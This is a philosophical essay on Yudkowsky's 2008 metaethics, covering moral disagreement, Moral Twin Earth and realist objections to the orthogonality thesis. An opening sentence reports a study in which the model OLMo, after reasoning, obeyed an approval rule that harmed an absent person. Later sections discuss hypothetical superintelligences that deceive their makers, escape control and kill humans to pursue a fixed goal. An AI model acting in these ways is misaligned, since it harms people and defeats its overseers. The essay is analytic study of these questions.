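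Getting OLMo to reason about what was at stake before it acted brought its choices closer to its judgements. But in a separate set of scenarios, this reasoning also moved the model towards obeying a written rule about getting approval, even though obeying it would harm somebody who wasn't there.

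## Whether people with different values disagree about morality

If a paperclip maximizer knows what humans call wrong and does it anyway, it doesn't disagree with us about what is wrong. Two people arguing about abortion do seem to disagree, since both want to do what is right and they give opposite answers. But if "right" means what each person would value on reflection, they may be answering different questions. Several readers raised this problem with Yudkowsky in August 2008.

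### Six billion rightnesses

In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to restate his theory more simply. He argued that once we have listed everything a person values, such as truth, happiness and her friends' lives, there is no further property for "good" to refer to. A commenter called Roko replied that this defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person on the planet, all of them different.

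Yudkowsky answered that his metaethics was "real and objective, just not universal". He uses "good" to mean things like the child being off the train tracks, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or feelings. Roko thought Yudkowsky had merely written down his own feelings and claimed objectivity for them, and that someone with different feelings could do the same. He asked how the two could have a sensible conversation if one insisted on using "morality" for his own version.

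Another reader asked how the theory differed from personal preference, and Yudkowsky proposed testing whether the right choice changes when your preferences do. If you came to like almonds more than walnuts, it would be right for you to choose almond praline over rocky road, so the choice of ice cream depends on your tastes. But if you came to like murder, murder would still be wrong. The test separates morality from taste within one person's thinking, but it doesn't help with Roko's problem, because a paperclip maximizer's goal passes it as well as ours does. If the maximizer imagined coming to want pencils, it would judge by its present goal that it ought to keep making paperclips.

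Richard Chappell, the philosopher who later compared the theory to rigid designation, made the objection more precise in the same comments. His argument runs as follows:

1. When Bob says "Abortion is wrong", his statement is true if and only if Bob's norms prohibit abortion.
2. When Sally says "No, it isn't", her statement is true if and only if Sally's norms permit abortion.
3. Bob's norms might prohibit abortion while Sally's permit it.
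4. Both statements would then be true, so they would not contradict each other.
5. But Bob and Sally are contradicting each other.
6. The theory is therefore mistaken about what they mean.

Chappell takes the fifth step as a given that any adequate theory has to fit. One reader doubted it, and compared Bob and Sally to two children who argue over whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better and wrongly believe they disagree about a deep fact. Another thought abortion was a poor example, because everyone might agree about it after hearing all the arguments. He suggested instead an AI that maximizes pencils and one that maximizes paperclips, which need not disagree about any fact.

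### Moral Twin Earth

Chappell's argument closely resembles one that philosophers already knew. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, used it to revive J. L. Mackie's charge that objective moral facts would be very strange. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If one of them says "Water is not H₂O" and a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O", both are right, because their words refer to different liquids.

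Moral words might also get their reference from causes. In *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), Chappell gives the example of a theory on which "right" refers to whatever property of actions regulates people's practices of praise and blame. On Earth this might be the property of producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, where people feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, it is the property of respecting certain duties. A visitor from Earth says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and her host says that it is not. According to the causal theory, both may be correct, as they were about water. Yet most people who consider the case feel that the two disagree about morality.

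According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the objection is that causal theories of reference are plausible for names and for words like "water" but not for moral words. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, describes it as a threat to the possibility of a moral realism in which natural facts determine the moral facts. In *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009), Horgan and Timmons used it against Frank Jackson's theory, which Yudkowsky had considered the closest to his own. Their method is to identify what a theory says fixes the reference of "right", imagine a second community where that thing is different, and ask whether the two communities could still disagree.

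We can apply the same recipe to the 2008 position by giving the two planets different idealised values, which produces Chappell's argument with planets in place of Bob and Sally. The position is in one way more vulnerable than Jackson's. *Moral Kombat* distinguishes disputes within a community from disputes between communities, using a woman, Sonya, and a man, Kano, who argue about gender inequality. If they come from the same community, they presumably mean the same by their words, and the dispute is straightforward. Difficulties begin if Kano comes from Outworld, where people think differently about the subject. But Yudkowsky starts with the individual, so on his view even a husband and wife who have always lived in the same village might mean different things by "wrong".

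Yudkowsky's position is less vulnerable in another way. The standards by which people praise and blame vary with their customs, but two peoples with very different customs might still value the same things after hearing all the arguments. Yudkowsky relied on this in his reply.

### Being wrong about one's own standard

On 10 August, Yudkowsky wrote a post responding to Chappell's objection. Chappell had written that we may suppose there is no disputing what Bob's morality prohibits. Yudkowsky disagreed, because Bob can't simply look up what his own morality implies. Even a very short computer program can have an output that nobody could guess from reading it. His example was a six-state, two-symbol machine that writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops.

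Bob might falsely believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world. He might have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. He might have rejected his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still decides the outcome when he weighs the considerations. Or he might have picked up moral rules that he would drop if he stopped believing that God's commands determine what is right. In each case, Bob sincerely says that abortion is wrong but may be mistaken by his own standard.

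Yudkowsky says that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and one of them could be wrong about it. The table shows what this implies, using "standard" to mean a person's idealised values.

| Bob's standard | Sally's standard | Bob: "It is wrong" | Sally: "It is not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids abortion | Forbids abortion | True | False |
| Permits abortion | Permits abortion | False | True |
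| Forbids abortion | Permits abortion | True | True |
| Permits abortion | Forbids abortion | False | False |

If both standards give the same verdict on abortion, exactly one of Bob and Sally is mistaken, as in any ordinary dispute. Yudkowsky thinks most human disputes are like this. If Bob's standard forbids abortion and Sally's permits it, this is Chappell's case. Oddly, both could also have misjudged what their own standards imply, so that full reflection would make them switch sides and keep arguing.

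Yudkowsky accepts that Bob and Sally can't tell which of these situations they are in, because nobody can write out the computation behind "right". He imagines an unusually sophisticated Bob and Sally who agree to treat the question as a shared one until somebody proves otherwise. If their standards turned out to differ on it, they would have been wrong to think they disagreed. He says the pencil maximizer and the paperclip maximizer don't disagree either, and calls them "just different optimization processes". But he warns against saying this about another human whose arguments you dislike.

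Yudkowsky also complained that Chappell was treating a philosophical intuition as if it could not be wrong, which is a fair point about intuitions in general. Chappell answered that he had only stipulated Bob's and Sally's standards to see what the theory implies. He thought they could still disagree, even if one or both were impervious to rational argument, and that denying this was at least a significant drawback. It is a significant drawback, because people who argue about abortion don't think they need a complete account of both their minds to know whether they disagree.

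### Three people and a pie

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a moral dispute is about dividing a pie. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, three people find a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's idea of what is fair.

Xannon sounds the most reasonable of the three, but his rule works badly. Suppose that he takes equal account of everyone's ideas by averaging them, his own included. If we list the shares of Zaire, Yancy and Xannon in that order, Zaire proposes (1, 0, 0) and Yancy proposes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Xannon's proposal *x* has to satisfy

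*x* = [(1, 0, 0) + (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) + *x*] / 3,

which gives *x* = (⅔, ⅙, ⅙). Zaire gets two thirds of the pie as a reward for demanding all of it. If all three people held Xannon's view, the condition would be *x* = (*x* + *x* + *x*)/3, and every possible division would satisfy it. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair would be circular. The word needs some content of its own, and in this simple case he takes that to be equal division.

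Zaire may reject a third of the pie for several reasons. He may share the others' idea of fairness but reason badly from it. Yudkowsky imagines a case where there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive. Somebody still insists on equal slices, so all of them starve, even though the idea of equity he started from supports drawing lots. Zaire may also have his facts wrong, perhaps thinking there is a second pie. Or he may use "fair" to mean something else, in which case he and the others simply want different things.

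The others can try to find out which it is by asking Zaire what he would say in somebody else's place. He has given Yancy and Xannon a reason to weigh if he claims the pie because he is the hungriest and would give it up to anyone hungrier, but not if he claims it only because he is Zaire. In an earlier, five-person version of the story, Yudkowsky calls this character Dennis and says his demand will not persuade anyone else. Yudkowsky would have the other four give Dennis a fifth of the pie and hold him off by force if he tries to take more.

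Yancy might call Zaire unfair even if Zaire means something different by the word and is past persuading, because Xannon has yet to decide whose side to take. Yudkowsky once made a similar point about rights. A cynic thought that talk of rights was empty, since a mugger can claim a right to take your wallet as easily as you can claim a right to keep it. Yudkowsky replied that claiming the right means saying that third parties should help you keep the wallet, and that fourth parties should applaud them for it. He did not offer this as a definition of "should", because someone who travelled back to a time when nobody objected to slavery should still help slaves escape.

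### How much overlap the reply needs

The pie is an easy case because almost everyone thinks of dividing it into thirds. Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell also has to work for questions that have divided people for centuries, and whether it does depends on how similar those people's idealised values are.

People can lead very different lives by the same standard. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a later LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's reply, imagined that Bob lives for his family and Sally for athletics. They may well agree that he should go to his sister's concert tonight and that she should train. Two standards also don't have to match everywhere for an argument to bear on both. If I want to know whether 35 is divisible by 4 and you want to know whether it is divisible by 6, we are asking different questions, but the fact that 35 is odd settles both. Bob's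 and Sally's standards need to overlap only enough to give the same answer about abortion.

We can't assume that they have even this much. Suppose nine people in ten would condemn a certain act on full reflection and the tenth would accept it. Two people picked at random would then reach the same verdict with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

But two people who are arguing about the act are not a random pair, because they have already given opposite answers. Suppose each person's present opinion has an 80% chance of matching his or her own standard, independently of the other's. The probability that the standards of an arguing pair agree is then

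(0.82 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.82 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8² + 0.09 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.68.

If people know themselves better, so that the chance of a match is 95%, the probability falls to about 0.32. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change follows from the 2008 position. On that view, the better two people understand their own values, the more likely they are to be talking past each other when they seem to disagree. Ordinarily, though, if a quarrel survives after both sides have corrected every factual mistake and cleared up every confusion, we think they disagree about something fundamental.

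In 2011, a LessWrong reader asked how a disagreement that nobody could resolve even in principle differs from two people talking past each other. The difference is sometimes clear. If I say that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and you say the number was odd, no evidence will ever settle the matter, but we are talking about the same hairs and one of us is right. A robust realist thinks moral disagreements can be like this. Yudkowsky can't say the same about two people whose standards differ, because he thinks there is nothing beyond the two standards for them to be right or wrong about.

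### The psychological unity of humankind

Yudkowsky expects human standards to overlap because he thinks human brains have nearly the same design. He took the argument from evolutionary psychology. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how there could be a universal human nature when every person is genetically unique. They answered that a complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes working together, and because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, those genes will only reliably occur together if nearly everyone has them.

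Suppose, for simplicity, that people carry one copy of each gene and that an adaptation needs ten genes. If each gene is present in half the population, independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, and that person's children will probably lack some of them. If each gene is present in 99% of people, about 90% have all ten. Yudkowsky's June 2008 post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* describes how such an adaptation evolves. If gene B is useful only when gene A is present, natural selection will not favour B much until nearly everyone has A. Complex machinery therefore tends to be common to the whole species.

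Anthropologists offer another kind of evidence. The LessWrong wiki entry *Human universal* mentions Donald Brown's list of over a hundred traits found in every culture ever studied. It also says that people everywhere feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise and show them with the same facial expressions, but marks this claim as needing a citation.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders applied the argument to morality in the comments on *Inseparably Right*. He reasoned that our concern for morality depends on complicated evolved machinery, which nearly everyone must therefore share in much the same form. He added that abortion wasn't really a moral debate, because people disagree about it only when some of them are wrong about souls. Chappell replied that the defender clearly didn't know the strongest arguments against abortion. After reading one, the defender still thought it was wrong,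 but he conceded that its mistake was "one of moral reasoning and not merely factual".

The evolutionary argument is good evidence that people share the machinery for making moral judgements, but much weaker evidence that they would reach the same judgements. Children everywhere share the machinery for learning a language, yet they grow up speaking thousands of different ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply gave the example of sexual orientation, which depends on complex shared machinery but still varies, and those in the minority are neither defective nor misinformed. Yudkowsky answered that the values we would enforce on other people don't include heterosexuality, or a taste for pepperoni pizza. That is a sensible limit on enforcement, but the commenter's point was only about how much human minds can differ. Although the shuffling of genes keeps a complex organ from being present in some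 people and absent in others, it still allows people to differ in how strongly they feel sympathy or how much they mind disloyalty.

An exchange among the readers also served as an unplanned test. One said that he didn't eat steak because cows might feel pain and fear death, and he was unsure what his morality implied about eating them. He asked whether brain scans or behavioural experiments on cattle could bring him and the steak-eaters into agreement. Two steak-eaters replied that they could accept everything he had suggested about cows and would still eat steak. Yudkowsky asked one of them whether he would eat Yoda, the wise alien from *Star Wars*. The man replied that he would eat creatures that could feel, but not intelligent ones. Agreement on the facts had not ended the dispute, but the readers had exchanged only a few comments and were far from having heard all the arguments.

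Yudkowsky did not claim to know how far people would agree. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says there is much cause to hope for "overlap and coherence" among neurologically intact humans. What they would approximately believe after a million years of thought might be a lot closer than their present heated arguments suggest, he says, "Or it might not." He also thought we can learn little from the amount of moral disagreement today, because greater knowledge might resolve some disputes and reveal others. This is reasonable, but it means his reply to Chappell depends on agreement that he only hopes for.

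### If human standards diverge

Some people may already be outside the common standard. Yudkowsky suggested that a psychopath still shares it if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. One reader thought it far more extreme to claim that no psychopath among 6.5 billion people would refuse the pill than to claim that some would. Another asked about ordinary people who would take a pill to become psychopaths. The test would put any such people outside the standard too, even if they are kind now.

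Yudkowsky could respond to divergence by changing what "wrong" refers to. His sophisticated Sally asks Bob whether his view of abortion is one "of which most humans ought to be persuadable", which suggests a standard based on people in general. On one such standard, an act is wrong if everyone's idealised values condemn it. Bob and Sally would then be talking about the same thing, whatever their own idealised values were. But murder would not be wrong if even one psychopath would refuse the pill.

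We could leave him out by counting only neurologically intact people, but we would need a way to decide who is intact that doesn't depend on whether they share our values. The commenter who brought up sexual orientation objected that anyone who dismisses the tails of the distribution as defective, then announces that humanity agrees, has assumed what he set out to prove. We could instead count an act as wrong only if nearly everyone, say 99%, would condemn it. Murder would probably still count as wrong. But if abortion divided humanity more evenly, even after full reflection, it would not, and Sally would be right by default even if most people's idealised values agreed with Bob's.

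An AI designer would face this problem in practice. Roko asked whose notion of rightness would go into the machine, and proposed the most commonly accepted values of his own society, "namely rational western values". Yudkowsky replied that Roko had very little perspective on his place in history. He said his own proposal, to work from the extrapolated values of all humanity, was meant to avoid taking over the world, or "not being a jerk", as far as possible, and was never supposed to produce a notion of rightness that everyone on the planet would accept. That reason for consulting everyone would still hold if people's standards diverged, and would arguably matter more.

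### Clashing without contradicting each other

Defenders of a theory like Yudkowsky's can also accept that Bob and Sally may both be saying something true. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, takes up this option for the two planets. It is easier to accept if we can explain why the visitor and her host seem to disagree, and Yudkowsky has an explanation. People nearly always argue with others they take to share their standard, so they are used to treating moral disputes as contradictions and may do so even in the rare case where the standards differ. Horgan and Timmons don't think we should explain away the intuition that the two disagree. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, they defend it against Jorn Sonderholm, who had argued that it was unreliable.

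Other philosophers have tried to show that two people can disagree even if what they say is compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* gives the example of Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. Cognitivists say that Jane and Eric have incompatible beliefs. The alternative is that their attitudes clash. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed this idea of "disagreement in attitude" in the 1930s and 1940s. If two friends plan to dine together, and one wants a restaurant with music while the other wants somewhere quiet, they disagree about where to eat even if they agree on every fact about the restaurants.

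The 2008 position can accommodate disagreement in attitude. Bob's word "wrong" can refer to a fixed standard while he also uses it to oppose abortion and to get others to oppose it. Zaire and Yancy then disagree in attitude about the pie, whatever each of them means by "fair". But so do a human and a paperclip maximizer that want the same steel. Yudkowsky allowed that one could stretch the word "disagreement" to cover agents that have no arguments to offer each other. He preferred not to, because he wanted to distinguish people we can argue with from machines we can only try to stop.

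The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed in 2013 that some disputes are really about how to use a word. Two sportswriters listing the century's greatest athletes may argue about whether a racehorse can be an athlete. Both know all about the horse, and each may be using "athlete" correctly in his own sense, but both care who gets on the list. Bob and Sally may likewise be arguing about which acts to call "wrong", which matters because people punish and shun those who do what they call wrong.

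This describes some moral arguments well, but Yudkowsky would have trouble relying on it. If Bob and Sally are arguing about how they *should* use the word "wrong", we need to know whose "should" they mean, and their standards may differ about that too. Yudkowsky himself says that people can't disagree about which standard should direct their actions unless they already mean the same thing by "should". Bob and Sally might just be pressing each other to use the word in a certain way, without claiming that anyone should, but then their dispute is another disagreement in attitude. Yudkowsky also cares little about the word itself, as he made clear in rejecting the comparison with rigid designation.

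*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) combines the two approaches in a way that suits Yudkowsky's position better. It treats ordinary moral judgements as beliefs about natural facts, but treats the last "ought" before someone acts as expressing a decision. Suppose Bob and Sally sit on a board that must decide whether to open a clinic. Bob says that abortion is wrong by his standard, Sally says that it is not wrong by hers, and both are right. When Bob concludes "We ought to refuse" and Sally concludes "We ought to approve", their conclusions conflict because the board can't do both. Yudkowsky could accept this and keep everything he says about "right" and "wrong", but he would have to give up his claim that every use of "should" or "really better" names some fixed standard, since the last "ought" would not name anything.

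These accounts would not satisfy Chappell, because they all allow Bob and Sally to clash without either being mistaken. In the 2011 discussion, he said that even an agent radically different from us could share our moral concepts, if it aspired as we do to a standard independent of anyone's mind. Bob and Sally would then be talking about the same thing, even if neither could ever persuade the other. This view is probably closest to how people understand their own moral arguments, but Yudkowsky can't adopt it, because he thinks there is no such standard. If he is right, two people who both aspire to one genuinely disagree but are both wrong, like villagers arguing over which witch soured the milk.

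## Whether the position answers the realist objection to orthogonality

Some realists draw a comforting conclusion from the idea of a moral standard that doesn't depend on anybody's mind. They expect a superintelligence to find the standard and follow it, which would make the orthogonality thesis false. The mathematician Olle Häggström gave this objection a precise form in 2018, and the philosopher Leonard Dung discusses it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* With every step written out, it has four premises:

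1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Whoever grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would prevail over any other goals.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would act morally, so no superintelligent paperclip maximizer could be willing to kill us for our iron. The table shows where each view conflicts with the argument.

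| View | Premise it rejects | What it can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Error theory | 1 | Moral truths would move every mind, if there were any |
| Moral scepticism | 2 | There are moral truths, but nobody can know them |
| The 2008 position | 3 | There are moral truths, and a superintelligence could work them out |
| Externalist realism, such as Brink's | 3 | The same, though the truths may hold independently of anyone's attitudes |
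| Smith's internalism | 3 as worded | Moral judgements move every mind that is practically rational |
| Internalism about weak motives | 4 | Moral judgements move every mind, but other goals may outweigh them |

The 2008 position grants the first premise, because some acts really are right by the fixed computation. It can also grant the second, because a superintelligence could work out, at least roughly, which acts those are. It denies the third, because only some minds care about the result.

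A realist could make the third premise true by definition, by counting something as a moral truth only if it motivates every mind that grasps it. But then she would have to show that any moral truths exist. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he would have had to become an error theorist if he had thought that goodness must motivate every mind.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. The Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, enough for 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. Suppose a maximizer has come to care a little about human life but can get the iron only by killing all eight billion of us. It will spare us only if it values each life at more than 2.5 × 10¹⁷ paperclips. Motivational internalism implies only that moral judgements move us "at least somewhat", which may be much less than this.

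Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show how popular the main premises are. About 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If the two questions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would be both realists and internalists. The real share is probably lower, because realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to be externalists. And many internalists hold only a conditional view like Smith's, which isn't enough for the objection.

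### Reasons that bind every rational agent

A robust realist who is also an externalist has no reason to reject orthogonality. To use robust realism as an objection to it, a realist needs to show that any mind that can make plans must already be committed to morality.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that an agent acting for a purpose regards that purpose as good. It needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so it must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. But its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it must grant the same right to every other agent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, his 2013 defence of orthogonality, Stuart Armstrong notes that at least one writer on AI morality has started from Gewirth's argument.

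The maximizer needs its freedom to make paperclips, so it will want us to leave it alone, but it need not think that we owe it this or that it has a right to it. Similarly, a burglar wants the householder to stay asleep without believing that the householder has a duty to sleep. If the maximizer claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to us.

Christine Korsgaard has defended a related Kantian view, on which seeking a consistent policy for acting is enough to make an agent ethical. Allan Gibbard replied that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly consistent. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, agrees that such a Caligula seems possible, but thinks a superintelligence would have certain beliefs about itself that, together with a demand for consistency, would lead it to ethics.

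### Learning what the goal is

Petersen begins by pointing out that even a simple-sounding goal like "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves a lot undecided. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap if anybody used them. It also doesn't specify whether a clip counts if it can never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so a machine with any but the simplest goal would have to learn what its goal is.

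It is hard to see how a machine could learn to reject one of its basic goals. If it drops a goal because the goal fails some standard, then that standard was its real goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the machine can aim for overall coherence among its beliefs and goals. He thinks this standard is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to count as a goal.

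He then argues that coherence requires an agent to take account of goals other than its current ones. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman called Hortense who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He argues that software that can copy and divide itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it will cooperate with its descendants too. It will also see that it is a descendant of its designers, who wanted paperclips people could use. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, she got her own goals partly from other people. The machine will therefore look for coherence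 among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from descendants to designers. A maximizer has a reason to protect its descendants' goals, because those descendants will make the paperclips it wants. It has no such reason to serve its designers once it can manage without them. Similarly, a woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop can understand exactly what they intended and still become a dentist.

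Petersen can answer that she already knows what she wants, whereas a machine still working out its goal has little evidence besides its makers' intentions. But those intentions are good evidence only if the machine is trying to find out what its makers meant, and Bensinger thought programmers would have to build that aim into the seed AI.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He summarizes his argument in six steps. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% for all six to have a 30% chance of being true. He also allows that the argument may fail for a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. He notes that the ethical reasoning he has in mind looks close to what Yudkowsky proposed for Friendly AI in 2004. They agree to that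 extent about how a good superintelligence would think, but Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to think that way only if somebody has built it to.

### Whether a general intelligence would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who warn of superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control is about general intelligence, like ours but greater. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense. But humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. The two claims together therefore don't show that superintelligence threatens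 humanity.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would need to be able to think that bribing its opponent would help it win, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They ask why such a machine should be unable to think that ruling the world would cause suffering, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

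Nothing prevents it from thinking these things. It would need to know that its rule would cause suffering, because people who suffer are likely to resist. It could even know that some things are more important than Go, in our sense of "important". As Dung points out, the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions.

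The example of the general also supports this reply. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war. If she then asks whether the war is worth winning, she will consider other things she cares about, such as her soldiers' lives. AlphaGo+++ has only one final goal and, like the AI that was to build Biko's heaps, has nothing else to judge that goal by.

Müller and Cannon consider a reply of this kind, in which the machine has moral insight but no moral motivation, and think it would need a lot of defending. The 2008 position offers a defence by explaining how a mind could know what "right" refers to without wanting to do what is right. Müller and Cannon add that anyone who accepts the reply no longer needs orthogonality to argue that AI is dangerous. This is correct, because a superintelligence with one bad goal would be dangerous even if it couldn't have many other goals.

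Still, people do change their deepest goals, and a defender of orthogonality has to explain why machines might not. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be like our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because a hunger striker can act against his drive to eat, even if he can't get rid of it. Dung's better suggestion is that humans and machines are very different, and that whatever fixes a machine's goals may have nothing to do with its reasoning.

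Bostrom agrees that an intelligent machine might sometimes rewrite its final goals, for example to win the trust of others who can inspect its code, or because it already wants to become compassionate. In both cases the machine makes the change because its existing goals favour it. A paperclip maximizer at the mercy of humans might even make itself moral if that were the only way to get any paperclips made.

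Even if the realist objection succeeded, we would not necessarily be safe. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't wish to advocate it, and they add that extinction might come about without harming anyone. A superintelligence bound to do what is right might accept that view. Dung says that if extinction really were good, we probably ought not to resist it, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed when he was young.

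### Knowing what agony is like

AlphaGo+++ might know that torture hurts without ever having felt pain. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering in all living things, thinks such a machine would be missing a fact. He pressed the point against Yudkowsky in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote. The FAQ illustrated rational choice with Jane, a woman choosing a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane was irrational because she was ignoring a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed.

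His argument about superintelligence amounts to this:

1. A superintelligence would understand the world fully, including what agony feels like.
2. Nobody can know what agony feels like without feeling something of the kind.
3. Whoever feels agony is moved to end it.
4. Whose agony it is makes no difference to a mind free of egocentric bias.

A superintelligence would then be moved to end agony everywhere. This is a more serious defence of the claim that moral truths move whoever grasps them than any definition of "moral judgement", because it explains how the knowledge would produce the motive. Pearce distinguished "full-spectrum" minds, which understand experience from the inside, from unconscious "super-optimisers", and he did not claim that every powerful machine would have the knowledge.

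Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximizer needs only an accurate model of which actions lead to how many paperclips. It can represent the part of a human brain that makes a person want pain to stop, and predict everything that person will do, without itself wanting pain to stop. If that means it doesn't really know what pain is, Yudkowsky said, then by the same standard none of us knows what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer, since we would otherwise be making paperclips.

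He also said that when a mind can predict everything about our pain, "There is nothing left for it to understand". Many philosophers would disagree. They think that a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room learns something when she first sees red, however much she already knew about light and brains, and they can say the same of a machine that feels pain for the first time. But he doesn't need such a strong claim, because a machine that lacked this knowledge could still predict what we will do and defeat us.

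The machine might still come to contain some pain because, as one reader pointed out, its simulations of suffering people could be detailed enough to suffer themselves. Part of the machine would then hate what was happening, but that part need not have any control over the machine's actions.

Pearce also gave an example that weakens his own case. He said that heroin can produce bliss without desire, and that other changes to the brain can produce desire without pleasure. If so, a mind could know at first hand how good bliss feels and not be moved to produce more of it. Agony may be different, but Pearce would have to show that a mind can't feel it without wanting it to stop.

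His last step needs more support too. He thinks selfishness rests on the illusion that each of us is at the centre of the universe. But I can know that my village is not the centre of the universe and still want the rain to fall here. Likewise, a mind could know that its own pain is no worse than anyone else's and still care only about its own.

Even if all of Pearce's steps are sound, the maximizer might avoid ever feeling agony. If it expected the feeling to make it kind, it would also expect to make fewer paperclips as a result. Pearce could reply that it would then fall short of full superintelligence. He would be right by his definition, but the maximizer could still harm us.

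### Values as a condition of thinking

Marc Geddes (2008) made an even bolder claim in *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, published on 1 September. He imagined Yudkowsky waking from cryonic suspension in about 2100 and learning from a superintelligence that he had been wrong about nearly everything. In the story, the purpose of the universe is to create beauty. Any mind must already have a basic sense of beauty in order to reason, because it uses that sense to judge which explanations are simple enough to take seriously. The story concludes that every truly general intelligence is therefore friendly by logical necessity.

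Geddes has Yudkowsky object that you can't teach morality to a rock. The superintelligence agrees but calls this a non sequitur. Yudkowsky had argued that a mind must be "created already in motion", with some ways of thinking that it didn't get from argument. Geddes accepts this and adds that the ways of thinking required for intelligence already contain the right values. If that were true, a mind without those values would lack intelligence, as the rock does.

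But the dialogue gives us little reason to believe it. A mind that learns from experience needs some way of preferring one hypothesis to another, and simplicity may be part of it. But this is a preference about what to believe, and a mind can prefer simple theories of metal while using them to make paperclips. Even a love of beauty would not make a superintelligence friendly, since it might think the Earth would look better covered in crystals. At the end, the imaginary Yudkowsky asks for the precise mathematics behind all this, and the superintelligence says it has the mathematics but doesn't provide it.

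Dung examines a more modest suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If they do, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity might seriously damage its general intelligence. Railton supports this partly with evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits.

Dung replies that a mind can understand morality without being motivated by it. This answers Railton if being "responsive" to somebody's fear means only noticing it. If it means caring about the fear, Railton is proposing that a mind can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals, which is what Dung says an opponent of orthogonality has to show. The evidence about psychopaths supports this proposal only weakly, because psychopaths are human beings whose brains have developed unusually,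 and we can't infer from them that a machine would need sympathy to become intelligent.

### Capable without being rational

Much of the trouble comes from the word "rational". Derek Parfit, who invented the example of indifference to future Tuesdays, thought such indifference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on this, but says that somebody with this indifference might still be highly intelligent in his sense. Petersen disagrees, because Hortense, who has this indifference, has to plot against herself and so plans badly. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, because its goal is the same every day.

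A realist can define rationality to include responding to moral reasons. Every fully rational machine will then be moral, but a machine that is not rational in this sense might still be able to design viruses, deceive its makers and take over factories. If the realist defines rationality by such abilities alone, she has to show that any machine with them will also be morally motivated, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

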